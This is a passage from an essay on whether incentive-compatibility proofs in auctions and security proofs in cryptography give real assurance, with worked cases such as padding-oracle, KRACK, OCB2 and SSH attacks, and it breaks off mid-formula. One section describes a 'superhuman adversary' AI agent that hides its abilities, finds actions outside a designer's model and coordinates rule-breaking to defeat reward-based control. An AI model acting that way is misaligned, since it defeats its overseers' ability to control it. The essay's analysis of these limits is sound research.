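# Provable Guarantees and Real Security in Auctions and Markets

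## What an incentive-compatibility proof promises

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have information the rule-writer lacks and who would often rather not reveal it. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' bids or reports into an outcome and payments. In an auction, the standard example, the seller wants the item to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know their values, and every bidder wants to pay less. The Nobel Prize's *Speed read* on the subject dates the theory to 1960 and credits it to Leonid Hurwicz, an economist at the University of Minnesota who shared the 2007 prize in economics.

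Hurwicz also supplied the central term, incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible if participants do best by reporting truthfully, under the model's assumptions. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in honour of Hurwicz, his fellow laureate, traces the idea to a 1972 paper. The paper showed that, with finitely many people, no incentive-compatible mechanism can guarantee an efficient outcome that also leaves everyone at least as well off as without trade, across a broad class of possible preferences. Positive guarantees therefore hold only in particular settings and depend heavily on the assumptions that define those settings.

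A game form specifies the actions each participant may take and the outcome each combination of actions produces. In a sealed-bid auction, the actions are bids and the outcome is a winner and a price. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), distinguishes the game form from the game, which also includes each player's preferences over the outcomes, expressed as payoffs. A legislature or an auction house can change the game form directly, but it must take people's preferences as given.

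Auction theorists usually begin by assuming private values, which means that each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, and nothing the other bidders know would change that figure. The assumption fits a painting bought to hang at home fairly well. It does not fit an oil field, because the field would be worth much the same to every company and each company has only its own estimate of that value.

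### Why truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction

Klemperer's (1999) survey of auction theory lists four standard types: ascending, descending, first-price sealed-bid and second-price sealed-bid. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so a bidder who values the item at 100 and bids 100 gains nothing by winning. To gain, it has to bid less, by an amount that depends on its guess about the other bidders. In the textbook case of two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between zero and a common maximum, each bids half its value in equilibrium.

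In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders no longer need to guess what others will bid. Suppose Ada values the item at 100 and Ben values it at 80, and let *p* be the highest bid anyone other than Ada makes. Ada pays *p* and gains 100 − *p* if she wins, and gains nothing if she loses.

- Suppose she bids too much, say 120. If *p* is below 100 she wins at the same price as with an honest bid, and if *p* is above 120 she loses either way. The bids differ in effect only when *p* lies between 100 and 120. At a *p* of 110 she pays 110 for something worth 100 to her and is 10 down, where an honest bid would have cost her nothing.
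- Suppose she bids too little, say 70. Now the result changes only when *p* lies between 70 and 100. Ben's 80 is in that range, so she loses an item she could have had for 80 and gives up a gain of 20.

If Ben bids 80 against Ada's 100, he loses and gains nothing. If he raises his bid to 90, he still loses. If he raises it to 110, he wins but pays 100, which leaves him 20 worse off.

Whatever Ada bids, she earns either 100 − *p* or zero (or, after a tie, a lottery between them), so no bid can earn her more than the larger of the two. A bid of 100 always earns exactly the larger. This holds whatever the other bidders value or believe, and whether or not they are sensible. A mechanism with this property is strategy-proof, meaning that it is incentive compatible whatever the other participants do. Many mechanisms guarantee only that honesty is best if the others are honest too.

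The theorem establishes which bid is best for a bidder, but bidders may not make that bid. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave four language models values between 0 and 49 dollars and put them into three-bidder second-price auctions. All four bid below value on average: Claude 3.5 Haiku by 0.5 dollars, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 1.6, GPT-4o by 3.3 and Gemma 3 27B by 5.3. People in laboratory auctions have mostly overbid. The models were old ones, picked because they still made mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models already bid close to truthfully. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compares two models under the same strategy-proof mechanism. The winning bid of llama-4-scout was exactly truthful in all 30 runs, while that of the smaller llama-3.1-8b was exactly truthful in only one of 30. This shows that bidders can fail to bid truthfully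 even when the rules make truthful bidding optimal, but thirty runs of a single task with two small models are thin evidence about anything else.

Part of the difficulty is that bidders can't easily see why truthful bidding is safe. At worst, an honest bid of 100 gains Ada nothing, while at best a bid of 90 gains her nearly 100, if nobody else turns up. She has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid to see that honesty never does worse. An ascending clock removes that step. As the price rises, she decides at each price whether to stay or leave. At 60, leaving gives her zero, and staying until the price reaches 100 can never give her less. Economists call such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof. With the clock, Gemma's average error fell from 5.3 dollars to 0.3 and GPT-4o's from 3.3 to 0.5.

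### The VCG payment

The second-price rule sells one item. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends it to any choice among outcomes. Every bidder reports a value for every possible outcome, the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the loss its presence causes the others. In symbols, if *x\** is the chosen outcome and *v<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is bidder *j*'s reported value for outcome *x*, bidder *i* pays

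$$\max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the highest total value the others could get without *i*, and the second is the total value they get with *i* present. With one item, Ben would get a value of 80 if Ada were absent but gets nothing when she is present, so she pays 80, as before.

Suppose now that a government sells two radio licences, North and South. Cara wants both or nothing and values the pair at 100. Dan wants only North, at 70, and Eve only South, at 60. Dan and Eve win because their values total 130. Without Dan, both licences would go to Cara, for a value of 100, but with him the others get only Eve's 60, so he pays the difference, 40. Without Eve, the others would again get 100, but with her they get Dan's 70, so she pays 30. If Dan reports any value above 40, he wins North and pays 40, and if he reports less, he loses it, so he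 has no reason to misstate his 70.

The mechanism works in general because bidder *i*'s payoff equals its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a term that *i* cannot influence. Bidder *i* therefore wants the mechanism to maximise the sum of those values, which is what it does when *i* reports truthfully.

### What the proof takes for granted

Ada's argument needed only a few lines because in it she could only name a number, and her gain was either 100 − *p* or zero. A deployed system is the mechanism as it runs with its software, operators, data feeds, participants and legal setting. People can do more in such a system, so the proof holds for it only if the following are also true.

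- Bidders act separately. If Ben agrees to stay at home and the next bid is 30, Ada pays 30 instead of 80, and the two of them have 50 to share.
- Bidders care only about this auction. If Ben knows that Ada will bid 100, he can bid 99 at no cost to himself and send her to next week's sale with 19 less to spend.
- Bidders are who they say they are. In the licence sale, one firm that faced only Cara could enter under two names, bid 100 for North and 100 for South, and pay nothing for either (two firms could arrange the same by agreement).
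- Winners pay what they owe. If Ben can walk away without penalty he may as well bid 500, take the item when the price comes out below 80 and disappear when it does not.
- The seller follows the rules. A seller who has looked into Ada's envelope can add an invented bid of 99. Once Ada suspects this she will shade her bid, and the auction has become a first-price auction under another name.
- The data inputs are true. Suppose Ben bids in a foreign currency and the auction converts his bid at a published rate. That rate is a reference price, a published or computed price that a mechanism takes as an input. If somebody pushes it up by 30 per cent, Ben's 80 counts as 104 and outranks Ada's 100.
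- The software does what the rules say. In the first llama-4-scout run of *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the script that collected the bids took the first number in each reply instead of the last. The model had numbered the steps of its reasoning, so the mechanism processed bids that nobody had made. The experimenters caught the error and ran the test again.

None of these entries contradicts the theorem, because Ada's bid is "best" only in comparison with other bids. Most of them describe an unmodelled action, one that a participant can take but the game form leaves out, such as colluding with a rival, registering twice, defaulting, forging a bid or moving a price feed.

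### The legal game inside a larger game

Hurwicz's lecture formalizes this point. Economists often describe a good mechanism by its Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Hurwicz disagrees with those who conclude that such an equilibrium enforces itself because nobody wants to leave it. Their conclusion assumes that players consider only the strategies the rules allow, and that some machinery exists to produce the outcomes the rules specify.

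Myerson therefore divides all feasible actions into legal and illegal ones. He says that people play the "true game", which contains both, even though the designer wants them to play the legal game. In his chess example, either player could grab the other's king at any moment, but doesn't because it would damage their reputation outside the game. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) models software agents in much the same way. It defines a law as a set of banned actions that agents can still take, and if all of them obey it, they play a smaller game within the full one.

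Write *C<sub>i</sub>* for player *i*'s legal actions and *D<sub>i</sub>* for everything player *i* can do, so that *D<sub>i</sub>* contains *C<sub>i</sub>* and more. *U<sub>i</sub>* is the player's payoff, now defined for illegal actions too, with fines, lost reputation and prison all counted in it. The subscript −*i* means "everyone except *i*". Hurwicz's strong condition for successful enforcement is that some legal action dominates every illegal one. For every player and every illegal action *d<sub>i</sub>* there must be a legal action *c<sub>i</sub>* such that

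$$U_i(c_i, d_{-i}) > U_i(d_i, d_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } d_{-i} \in D_{-i}.$$

In words, there is one way of obeying the law that leaves a player better off than the violation would, whatever the others do, even if they all break the law. (Hurwicz also allows a weaker version, in which the law-abiding player need only be no worse off.) Rules in ordinary life often fail this test. In *Breaking the rules*, a set of slides on play outside the rules, Hedges gives the example of a footballer who commits a foul for the good of the team, knowing the penalty and judging it worth accepting.

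Hurwicz himself thought the strong condition asked too much, since a normally law-abiding person may do badly by staying honest among crooks. Myerson proposes a weaker one. The legal game is enforceable if, for every player, every combination of legal actions *c*<sub>−*i*</sub> by the others, and every illegal action *d<sub>i</sub>*, there is a legal action *c<sub>i</sub>* such that

$$U_i(c_{-i}, c_i) > U_i(c_{-i}, d_i).$$

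As long as the other players act legally, a player always has some legal reply that does better than the violation. This requirement is weaker than Hurwicz's dominance in two ways. It doesn't cover what happens once other players break the rules, and it lets the better legal reply depend on what the others do, whereas dominance requires a single legal action that is always better.

Bribery shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Let Ada and Ben be the only bidders, and suppose that for 10 a corrupt clerk will discard the rival's bid, so that the briber wins at a price of zero. If both bribe him, he tosses a coin. The expected penalty (the fine times the chance of detection) is 100 for a lone offender. When both offend, the inspectors cannot keep up, and it drops to 10 each. The expected payoffs are then:

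| | Ben bids honestly | Ben bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ada bids honestly | Ada 20, Ben 0 | Ada 0, Ben −30 |
| Ada bribes | Ada −10, Ben 0 | Ada 30, Ben 20 |

Myerson's condition holds because a lone briber always ends up with a negative payoff and an honest bidder never does. Hurwicz's strong condition fails because, if Ben bribes, Ada does better by bribing too. It is an equilibrium for both bidders to be honest, and also for both to bribe. Both prefer the bribery equilibrium, which leaves the seller worse off.

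Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, make this objection to Myerson, arguing that his kind of enforcement fails when players coordinate on an illegal equilibrium that suits them better. They think a mechanism is effective only if people generally trust that every violator will be punished. Myerson sees the existence of several equilibria as a merit, because real institutions rest on custom and shared ideas of who is legitimate, and a theory that allowed only one stable outcome would leave no role for custom. Both can be right, in which case an auction's security rests partly on what bidders expect of one another, which no auctioneer sets, and on officials having their own reasons to punish violators.

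Trockel and Haake point out that Hurwicz and Myerson give each player a fixed list of legal actions, whereas in an older model by the economist Gérard Debreu, whether an action is legal can depend on what everyone else does. Their example is a committee that needs half its members present, so one member may stay away but they may not all do so. Bidding rings raise the same problem in auctions. Any firm may decline to bid, but several firms that decline by agreement are rigging the sale, so the offence cannot be defined by a separate list of permitted bids for each firm.

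### A superhuman adversary

Both conditions range over *D<sub>i</sub>*, so someone has to know what it contains. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in the preliminary paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, relax this requirement considerably. Their designer does not know which actions an AI agent can take, and the agent may hide abilities, though it cannot fake ones it lacks. In many cases the designer can still set rewards that make honesty and obedience worthwhile. But every action the agent might take must come from a "known finite universe", so the reward schedule does not cover actions left out of that universe.

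A superhuman adversary is an AI system better than any human team at finding profitable actions, inside or outside the rules, at carrying them out cheaply and at coordinating them with other participants. Each ability affects the bribery example differently. Finding unmodelled actions adds rows to the designer's table. Carrying them out cheaply changes the payoffs in the existing rows. If Ada can hide her bribery well enough to cut a lone offender's expected penalty from 100 to 60, she earns 30 by bribing when Ben is honest and only 20 by bidding honestly, so even Myerson's condition fails. Coordination lets both players switch from honesty to bribery together, which Myerson's condition never ruled out.

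Economists, cryptographers and regulators draw different lessons from this. Some think the proofs mislead, because they cover the moves a capable adversary has least reason to use and make people trust the whole system when they justify trust only in the modelled part. Others think the models can be extended to include each known attack, either in the game form or in an explicit statement of what an attacker can do, so that the theorem covers it. A third group relies on practical design and enforcement, meaning simple rules, checks on bidders, deposits, monitoring and penalties, and treats the theorem as one useful input among several.

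## The case that proofs give false assurance

The sceptics' argument is most developed in cryptography, where researchers have proved systems secure, companies and standards bodies have adopted them, and other researchers have then broken them.

### What "provably secure" means

A cryptographic proof of security has three parts. The security model is a formal definition of what an attacker can see and do and what counts as a break. The assumption is that some computational problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, is too hard to solve in practice. The reduction is a procedure that turns any successful attack within the model into a solution to that problem. If the problem is that hard, no such attack exists.

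In 1979, Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a short security reduction. The key's owner picks two secret primes and publishes their product, *N*. To send a message, which is a number below *N*, the sender squares it and sends the remainder after division by *N*. The owner uses the primes to find the numbers whose squares leave that remainder. The reduction shows that anyone else who could find those numbers could also factor *N*.

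To see why, take *N* = 77 and suppose that Frank, who doesn't know its factors, has a machine that finds such roots. He picks 10, squares it and gives the machine the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine gets the same input whichever of them Frank picked, so half the time it returns 32 or 45. Subtracting 10 from 45 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and subtracting 10 from 32 gives 22, which shares the factor 11. If the machine returns 10 or 67, he tries again with a new number. A real *N* has hundreds of digits, and no known method factors it on an ordinary computer in a useful time, so presumably no such machine exists.

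In that model the attacker only watches messages go by. Suppose instead that a server holds the key, decrypts whatever it receives and returns the result. Frank then needs no machine, because he can send the server 23, get back 45 and use it to factor the server's key. The same calculation that proves the scheme secure against an eavesdropper lets anyone who can request decryptions break it.

### Koblitz and Menezes's objections

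The best-known critics are Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they examined several typical results. They found some of the formal claims consistent with common sense, and for others they gave informal reasons to reject what the word "proof" suggested. They concluded that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is "of limited relevance here" and often leads to confusing and misleading papers.

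Koblitz and Menezes later criticized both the security models and the hardness assumptions used in proofs. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they found surprising uncertainty about the right definitions even for digital signatures and ordinary encryption, and objected that logically elegant definitions still leave out many types of attack. In *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography* (2010), they noted that a newcomer would expect proofs to rely on a few old, well-studied problems but instead finds "ornate and bizarre" ones. Few people have tried to solve a recently stated problem, so the lack of a known solution is weak evidence that it is hard.

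Critics have also complained about reductions that are too inefficient. Suppose a reduction turns an attack into a solution of the hard problem that takes 2<sup>60</sup> times as long, and the fastest solution takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2<sup>40</sup> steps, which a desktop computer can perform in a day. The scheme may be far stronger, but the proof does not show it.

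*Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (Lipton, 2010) lists four ways a security proof can fail. The theorem may be wrong, the model may omit attacks, the problem may be easier than assumed, or programmers may implement the protocol badly. Lipton, a computer scientist who disagrees with Koblitz on the whole but thinks he raises serious points, considers omitted attacks the main issue. He also recalls a 1976 talk by a researcher who expected to spend two years proving that his operating system satisfied a formula meant to express that a system leaks no data. Lipton went to the blackboard and proved that every function satisfies the formula.

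The cause of a failure isn't always obvious, even to experts. Lipton's main example was a 2007 protocol by Alexandra Boldyreva and three colleagues, which other researchers broke two years later. He thought the proof had allowed the attacker only a few basic operations and that the real attack used more. One of the protocol's designers replied under his post that the attack used only those operations and that their proof had contained a mistake. The difference matters because a wider model would cover an omitted attack, but finding a mistake in a proof takes more careful checking.

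### Four broken systems

In many security models, the attacker sees messages and public keys but not the computation that uses the secret key. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time this computation takes can reveal the key. Many systems, including RSA, raise a number *c* to a secret power. The usual method reads the power's binary digits from left to right. For each digit after the first, it squares the running result, then also multiplies by *c* if the digit is 1. For the power 13, which is 1101 in binary, the steps are square, multiply, square, square, multiply.

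Kocher's attacker knows the numbers *c* and times each whole computation. He guesses one digit, works out for which of the numbers the extra multiplication would be slow, and checks whether those computations took longer on average. Only a correct guess fits the timings, so he can recover the key digit by digit. In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that measurements of electric current can also reveal a key. On an unprotected smart card, squaring and multiplying can draw visibly different amounts of power, so one recording may show the whole sequence of steps and with it the key. Neither attack requires factoring, so the difficulty of factoring gives no protection.

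Serge Vaudenay's 2002 attack on cipher-block chaining (CBC), then a very common way to encrypt long messages, uses an error message. CBC cuts a message into blocks of, say, 16 bytes. To decrypt a block, the recipient applies the secret key to get an intermediate block, then combines it with the preceding ciphertext block by exclusive-or, which writes 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. Because a message seldom fills its last block, the sender pads it with one byte of value 1 if one byte is missing, two bytes of value 2 if two are missing, and so on.

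In 1997, four cryptographers proved that CBC hides messages from an attacker who can have texts of his choice encrypted. Their model did not let the attacker submit ciphertexts for decryption, but many real servers in effect did, because they answered a badly padded message with a recognisable error.

- The attacker takes the block he wants to read, puts a block of his own in front of it and sends both to the server.
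- He runs the last byte of his own block through its 256 possible values until the error stops. The padding is then valid, which nearly always means that the last decrypted byte is 1.
- Suppose the value that worked was 7. The intermediate byte must be 6, because 7 and 6 combine to 1.
- In the genuine message, the byte in that position of the preceding ciphertext block was, say, 75. Since 6 and 75 combine to 77, the code for the letter M, he has read one letter.

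The other fifteen bytes yield in much the same way, so the attacker reads the block in about 4,000 tries at most and never learns the key. (SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers, later fell to a related attack despite a proof of its own.)

Two sound proofs about WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi, left a gap between them. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to establish a fresh key. A 2005 proof established that this key stays secret, and a separate proof covered the encryption that uses it. In a research talk, Vanhoef (2017) listed both proofs among the reasons the exchange had looked secure, along with more than a decade in which nobody had found an attack beyond guessing passwords.

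Vanhoef and Piessens describe the attack in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), the paper behind that talk. When the third message arrives, the device installs the key and starts numbering the packets it sends from a fixed value. It encrypts each packet by exclusive-or with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. An attacker between the two parties blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third again. The device reinstalls the same key and restarts the numbering. Two packets are now encrypted with the same stream, which cancels out when the attacker combines them, so if he knows the contents of one he can read the other. According to a white paper version of *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, he can also take over connections and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages.

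The 2005 theorem still holds because the key never leaks. The encryption theorem also holds because it applies only when no number repeats. Neither proof covered installing the key. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, and a year later they found new variants of the attack that bypassed them.

The security proof itself was wrong for OCB2, a method that encrypts a message and attaches a tag so that the recipient can detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published the method and its proof in 2004, and the international standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed how to forge messages after seeing the encryption of a single, mostly known text.

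The method rests on a component that can run the underlying cipher in two ways, one safe for both encrypting and decrypting, the other cheaper and safe only for encrypting. Every block position has a label, and the component's own proof holds only if no label ever serves in both ways. OCB2 handles the last block of a message the cheap way and all earlier blocks the other way. The attacker therefore obtains the encryption of a two-block message and submits a forgery one block long. Position one, an ordinary block the first time, is now the last block, and its label has served both ways. If he gave the first block a particular publicly known value, he can make the forged block and its tag by exclusive-or from strings he already holds:

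$$C' = C_1 \oplus M_1, \qquad T' = M_2 \oplus C_2.$$

Here *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the two blocks of the original message, *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are their encryptions, *C′* is the forged block and *T′* is its tag. Two weeks after the forgery became public, another researcher took the first steps towards reading encrypted messages, and three days later a third announced a full method. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), who merged the three results, reported that ISO was removing OCB2 from its standards.

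### The economists' version

An incentive-compatibility theorem does not assume that a computational problem is hard. The game form, which specifies the players' possible actions and the resulting outcomes, plays the role of the security model. Klemperer, whose 1999 survey set out the standard theory, argued in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) that most of the theory's refinements matter less to a seller than the traditional concerns of competition policy, which are collusion, measures that keep rivals from entering, and predatory behaviour towards those who do enter.

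Low entry can ruin a sale even when the theorem holds. Suppose that Ada and Ben, the bidders from the earlier examples, face a second-price auction in which preparing a bid costs 2, and that Ben is nearly sure Ada's value exceeds his 80. He expects to lose, so he stays away, and Ada bids her true value of 100 and pays nothing. In a first-price auction, she would have to bid below her value without knowing his bid, so he might sometimes win, and that chance could be worth the 2 to him. The first-price auction may therefore earn more, even though the truthfulness theorem does not hold for it. Agreements between bidders can also ruin a sale, even when many firms take part.

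Klemperer's example of intimidation is the 1995 sale of mobile-phone licences in the United States. Pacific Telephone, the established phone company in California, made it known that it would not be beaten for Los Angeles. It also hired an auction theorist to lecture its rivals on the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Anyone who outbid the firm that knew the market best would probably have paid too much. Bidding stopped at about 26 dollars per inhabitant. Chicago, which the industry had thought less valuable but where the local phone company was not eligible to bid, fetched 31. The bidders in Los Angeles broke no rule, and the lectures on auction theory helped keep the price down.

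Michael Rothkopf, an operations researcher, criticized VCG in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (2007). Some of his reasons are burdens on honest participants. With 20 items on sale, there are more than a million possible packages to value, and computing the winners can take impossibly long. Limited cash also makes honest bidding difficult. A firm that has 60 to spend and values two licences at 60 and 50 cannot safely report both figures, so it has to guess which licence will sell for less, even though VCG was meant to remove such guessing.

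Other reasons on the list concern how people use the information and the rules. Truthful bids show the auctioneer, and perhaps suppliers and unions, exactly how much a winner could have paid, which weakens the winner's position in the next negotiation. Rothkopf also lists the invented bids and false names from the earlier examples, and only these bear on false assurance. A seller notices the problem of the million packages at the first attempt, whereas an auction with invented bids or false names looks from outside as if it had worked.

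### Did the proofs do harm?

The argument that cryptographers and economists share can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A proof covers only the actions in its model.
2. An attacker looks for profit wherever it can be found, and will therefore search where the model stops.
3. A proof draws the attention of designers, buyers and regulators away from there.
4. So a system with a proof may be less safe in use than the same system would have been without one.

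The first premise is true by definition. The second fits the timing and padding attacks, WPA2 and Pacific Telephone, but not OCB2, where the attackers stayed inside the model and the theorem was false. Together, the two premises show only that proofs are incomplete, which hardly anyone disputes. The claim that proofs do harm depends on the third premise.

OCB2 is the best evidence that proofs give false assurance. Inoue and Minematsu write that people widely believed the scheme secure "thanks to the provable security proofs", and the flaw went undetected in print for fourteen years. They found it while rereading the proof for educational purposes, and at first they tried to fix it because they were convinced that the design was sound. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". Yet reading the proof led them to the attack. The related schemes OCB1 and OCB3 escaped the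 attacks, and the repairs that Inoue and colleagues proposed for OCB2 have proofs of their own. A faulty proof also does not always mean a weak scheme. The 1994 proof of OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA, had a gap that went unnoticed until 2000, but the version people actually used turned out to be secure by a different argument.

The evidence on timing and power attacks concerns cryptographers' attitudes. In his slides *Leakage-Resilience and the Bounded-Retrieval Model*, Dodis (2009) summed up their usual response to such attacks as "Not our problem", with the blame going to engineers and programmers. That is the diversion the sceptics describe. But the slides also present schemes that provably survive some leakage of the key, so at least some theorists had taken up the problem. And Kocher's attacks worked on RSA whether or not the particular version had a proof, so it is hard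 to hold proofs responsible for them.

Vanhoef's talk lists the proofs among the reasons for confidence in WPA2, but the years without an attack must have reassured people too. WPA2's predecessor, WEP, came out in 1997 without such proofs, and researchers had broken it thoroughly by 2001. This is only one comparison, and the protocols differ in many other ways, but it is some evidence against the sceptics' conclusion.

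Defenders of proofs have mostly answered a blunter charge. In a 2007 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* (AMS), Koblitz called the idea of proving protocols secure "over-hyped" and a source of "false confidence". Koblitz's page for *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* (2007) collects the angry replies, including "snobbery at its purest". Barak's *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* answered that security proofs are ordinary mathematical proofs and give no more false confidence than proofs in calculus. Another *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* argued that the rare flawed proofs are a reason to check proofs carefully. Jonathan Katz, a cryptographer, commented on Lipton's post that anyone in the field who cares about practice understands the limits of proofs and treats them as an essential first step.

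These replies describe proofs correctly, but the sceptics' third premise is about how people respond to them. A buyer of Wi-Fi equipment or an official choosing a standard has seldom read the model and sees only the words "provably secure". The case of OCB2 suggests that specialists may also check a scheme less closely once it has a published proof.

The economic cases give the third premise less support. Sellers of large assets have rarely used the pure VCG mechanism, so they have had few occasions to take false assurance from its theorem. Nothing in the Los Angeles sale suggests that a theorem had reassured the government. Klemperer mainly criticizes where economists spend their effort, and the resulting harm would be research on the wrong questions.

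To show that proofs make systems less safe, someone would have to compare similar protocols with and without proofs, from the same years and in similar use, and record how long each survived and which parts outsiders examined. None of these cases includes such a comparison. OCB2 is good evidence that a proof can delay scrutiny of the property it claims to establish, and WPA2 is weaker evidence that this delay can extend to nearby parts the proof doesn't cover.

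## The case that models can be widened to cover more attacks

Defenders of proofs accept that a proof covers only its model, but they see this as an advantage because the proof states its model and its hardness assumption. Anyone who breaks a proven system must have broken the assumption, used an attack outside the model or exploited a mistake in the proof, and researchers can find out which. They can then add the attack to the next model and look for a system that resists it. If designers only believed that a system was strong, researchers have no explicit statement to correct after an attack.

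### The replies to Koblitz and Menezes

The longest reply to the 2004 critique was *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), by the theorist Oded Goldreich. He starts from the fact that in cryptography somebody is trying to make the system fail. The attacker acts after the designer has finished, and almost always does something the designer did not expect. Goldreich argues that the designer should therefore assume only a limit on the attacker's computing power, and nothing about the attacker's strategy. The designer's intuition is a poor substitute for proof because the attacker's intuition may be different.

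Goldreich argues that many of the failures critics blame on proofs come from inadequate definitions. Suppose a designer calls an encryption scheme secure if no attacker can work out the key. A "scheme" that ignores the key and sends every message in plain text meets this definition, and the proof that it does is correct. If the definition requires instead that nobody can recover the whole message, a scheme can meet it and still leave the first half unencrypted. Goldreich writes that people have adopted definitions of this kind, proved schemes secure under them and then seen the schemes broken. Better definitions require that an attacker learn nothing from the real system that he could not have learned if the messages had gone through an imaginary, perfectly private channel.

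Jonathan Katz similarly argued that a real attack on a proven scheme does not refute its proof, because a proof always refers to a particular definition and no single definition suits every setting. In a 2007 post on the blog Computational Complexity, he complained that Koblitz's latest essay "degenerates to name-calling" and belittles everyone who works in the field. Barak, in his *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, admitted that cryptographers had sometimes modelled attacks badly, but added that great minds had designed breakable systems long before anyone wrote security proofs.

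In *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård accepts that hardness assumptions are unproven, that loose reductions give little guidance on key sizes and that some model must always be chosen. But he thinks even a loose reduction is useful. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption, by sending a server altered ciphertexts and watching its error messages, without solving the mathematical problem behind RSA. If the standard had come with a reduction to that problem, in a model where attackers may submit ciphertexts, any efficient attack would also have given an efficient way to solve it, so an attack that avoided the problem could not have existed. For a particular key size this argument is not conclusive, because a loose reduction might turn a fast attack into a solution slower than the best known one. With larger keys, though,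 the attack would be a mathematical breakthrough, which design errors seldom produce.

Damgård also answers the complaint that designers add useless complications to make a proof go through. His example is an attacker who watches encrypted traffic on a network, breaks into one computer, reads its messages, and uses them to choose the next computer to attack. It seems obvious that he learns only the messages sent to the computers he has entered. When Damgård wrote, nobody had proved this for standard encryption, but a slower, more complicated kind did have a proof. The complication might be superfluous, or it might stop an attack nobody had thought of. In his view, practitioners who used the standard kind were doing nothing wrong as long as they understood that they were taking a risk.

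Goldreich and Damgård both criticize one popular model more harshly than its users tend to. Many proofs treat a hash function, which turns any input into a short scrambled string, as if it were a perfectly random function. Goldreich thinks this "random oracle" model is a good sanity check that people mistook for a guarantee, and that it has done more harm than good. Damgård describes a simple, natural-looking scheme that is secure with a random function but insecure with every real hash function. So two of the strongest defenders of security proofs accept the sceptics' claim that a proof can mislead the people who rely on it, but they would change the model and keep the proofs.

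### One full cycle: the encryption in SSH

SSH, the remote-login protocol, has been through this process several times. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre showed that its standard encryption leaked a little information to an attacker who could choose messages. They proposed small modifications and proved them secure. Their model was already wider than the usual one because it let decryption depend on earlier packets. They needed this because SSH includes each packet's number in its anti-tampering tag but never sends the number.

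Seven years later, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, used behaviour that this model left out. Every SSH packet begins with a four-byte length in the first encrypted block. The receiver must decrypt that block to learn how much more data to expect, and it can check the tag only after all of it has arrived.

- The attacker records a block he wants to read and sends it to the server as the first block of a new packet.
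- The server decrypts the block, takes its first four bytes as a length and waits for that much data.
- The attacker feeds it random blocks one at a time. When the server has enough, it checks the tag, finds it wrong and closes the connection with an error.
- The attacker has counted the blocks, so he knows what length the server read.

In the CBC method of encryption, which SSH used, that length gives away the original text:

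$$P = L \oplus c \oplus c'.$$

Here *P* is the first four bytes of the message block the attacker wanted, and *L* is the length the server read. The value *c* comes from the ciphertext block that originally preceded the target, and *c′* comes from the one that preceded it in its new position. The attacker has seen both ciphertext blocks.

The attack was weak against OpenSSH, the dominant software. OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths at once, so only about one try in 262,144 reached the waiting stage, and every try ended the connection. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the four bytes reliably only after modifying their test server to improve the odds. On an unmodified server, they recovered 14 bits several times, with an expected success rate of one in 16,384 tries, but never all 32. Still, according to the proofs, an attacker should have learned nothing.

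One variant with a proof would have been more vulnerable than the original. It used CBC with a fresh random starting block for each packet and sent that block with the packet, which lets the attacker choose it. If a user sent the same password over many connections, the attacker could try the possible starting blocks in order and recover 32 bits with certainty after at most 16,400 connections.

The 2002 model omitted the length field and assumed that decryption received a complete packet, so attackers in the model could not deliver data in pieces. It also used the same error symbol for every failure, whereas OpenSSH's errors differed visibly.

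Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, put these features in. Their attacker can send ciphertext in fragments of any size. Their receiver keeps a buffer, decrypts the first block early and acts on the length it finds, and failures of the length, the tag and the padding produce different errors. In this model they proved the security of SSH with counter mode, which encrypts by exclusive-or with a stream computed from the key and a running counter. The attacker submits pairs of messages, the system always encrypts the left one or always the right one, and he guesses which. His advantage is the distance between his chance of guessing correctly and one half. For up to 2<sup>32</sup> packets in each direction, the theorem says

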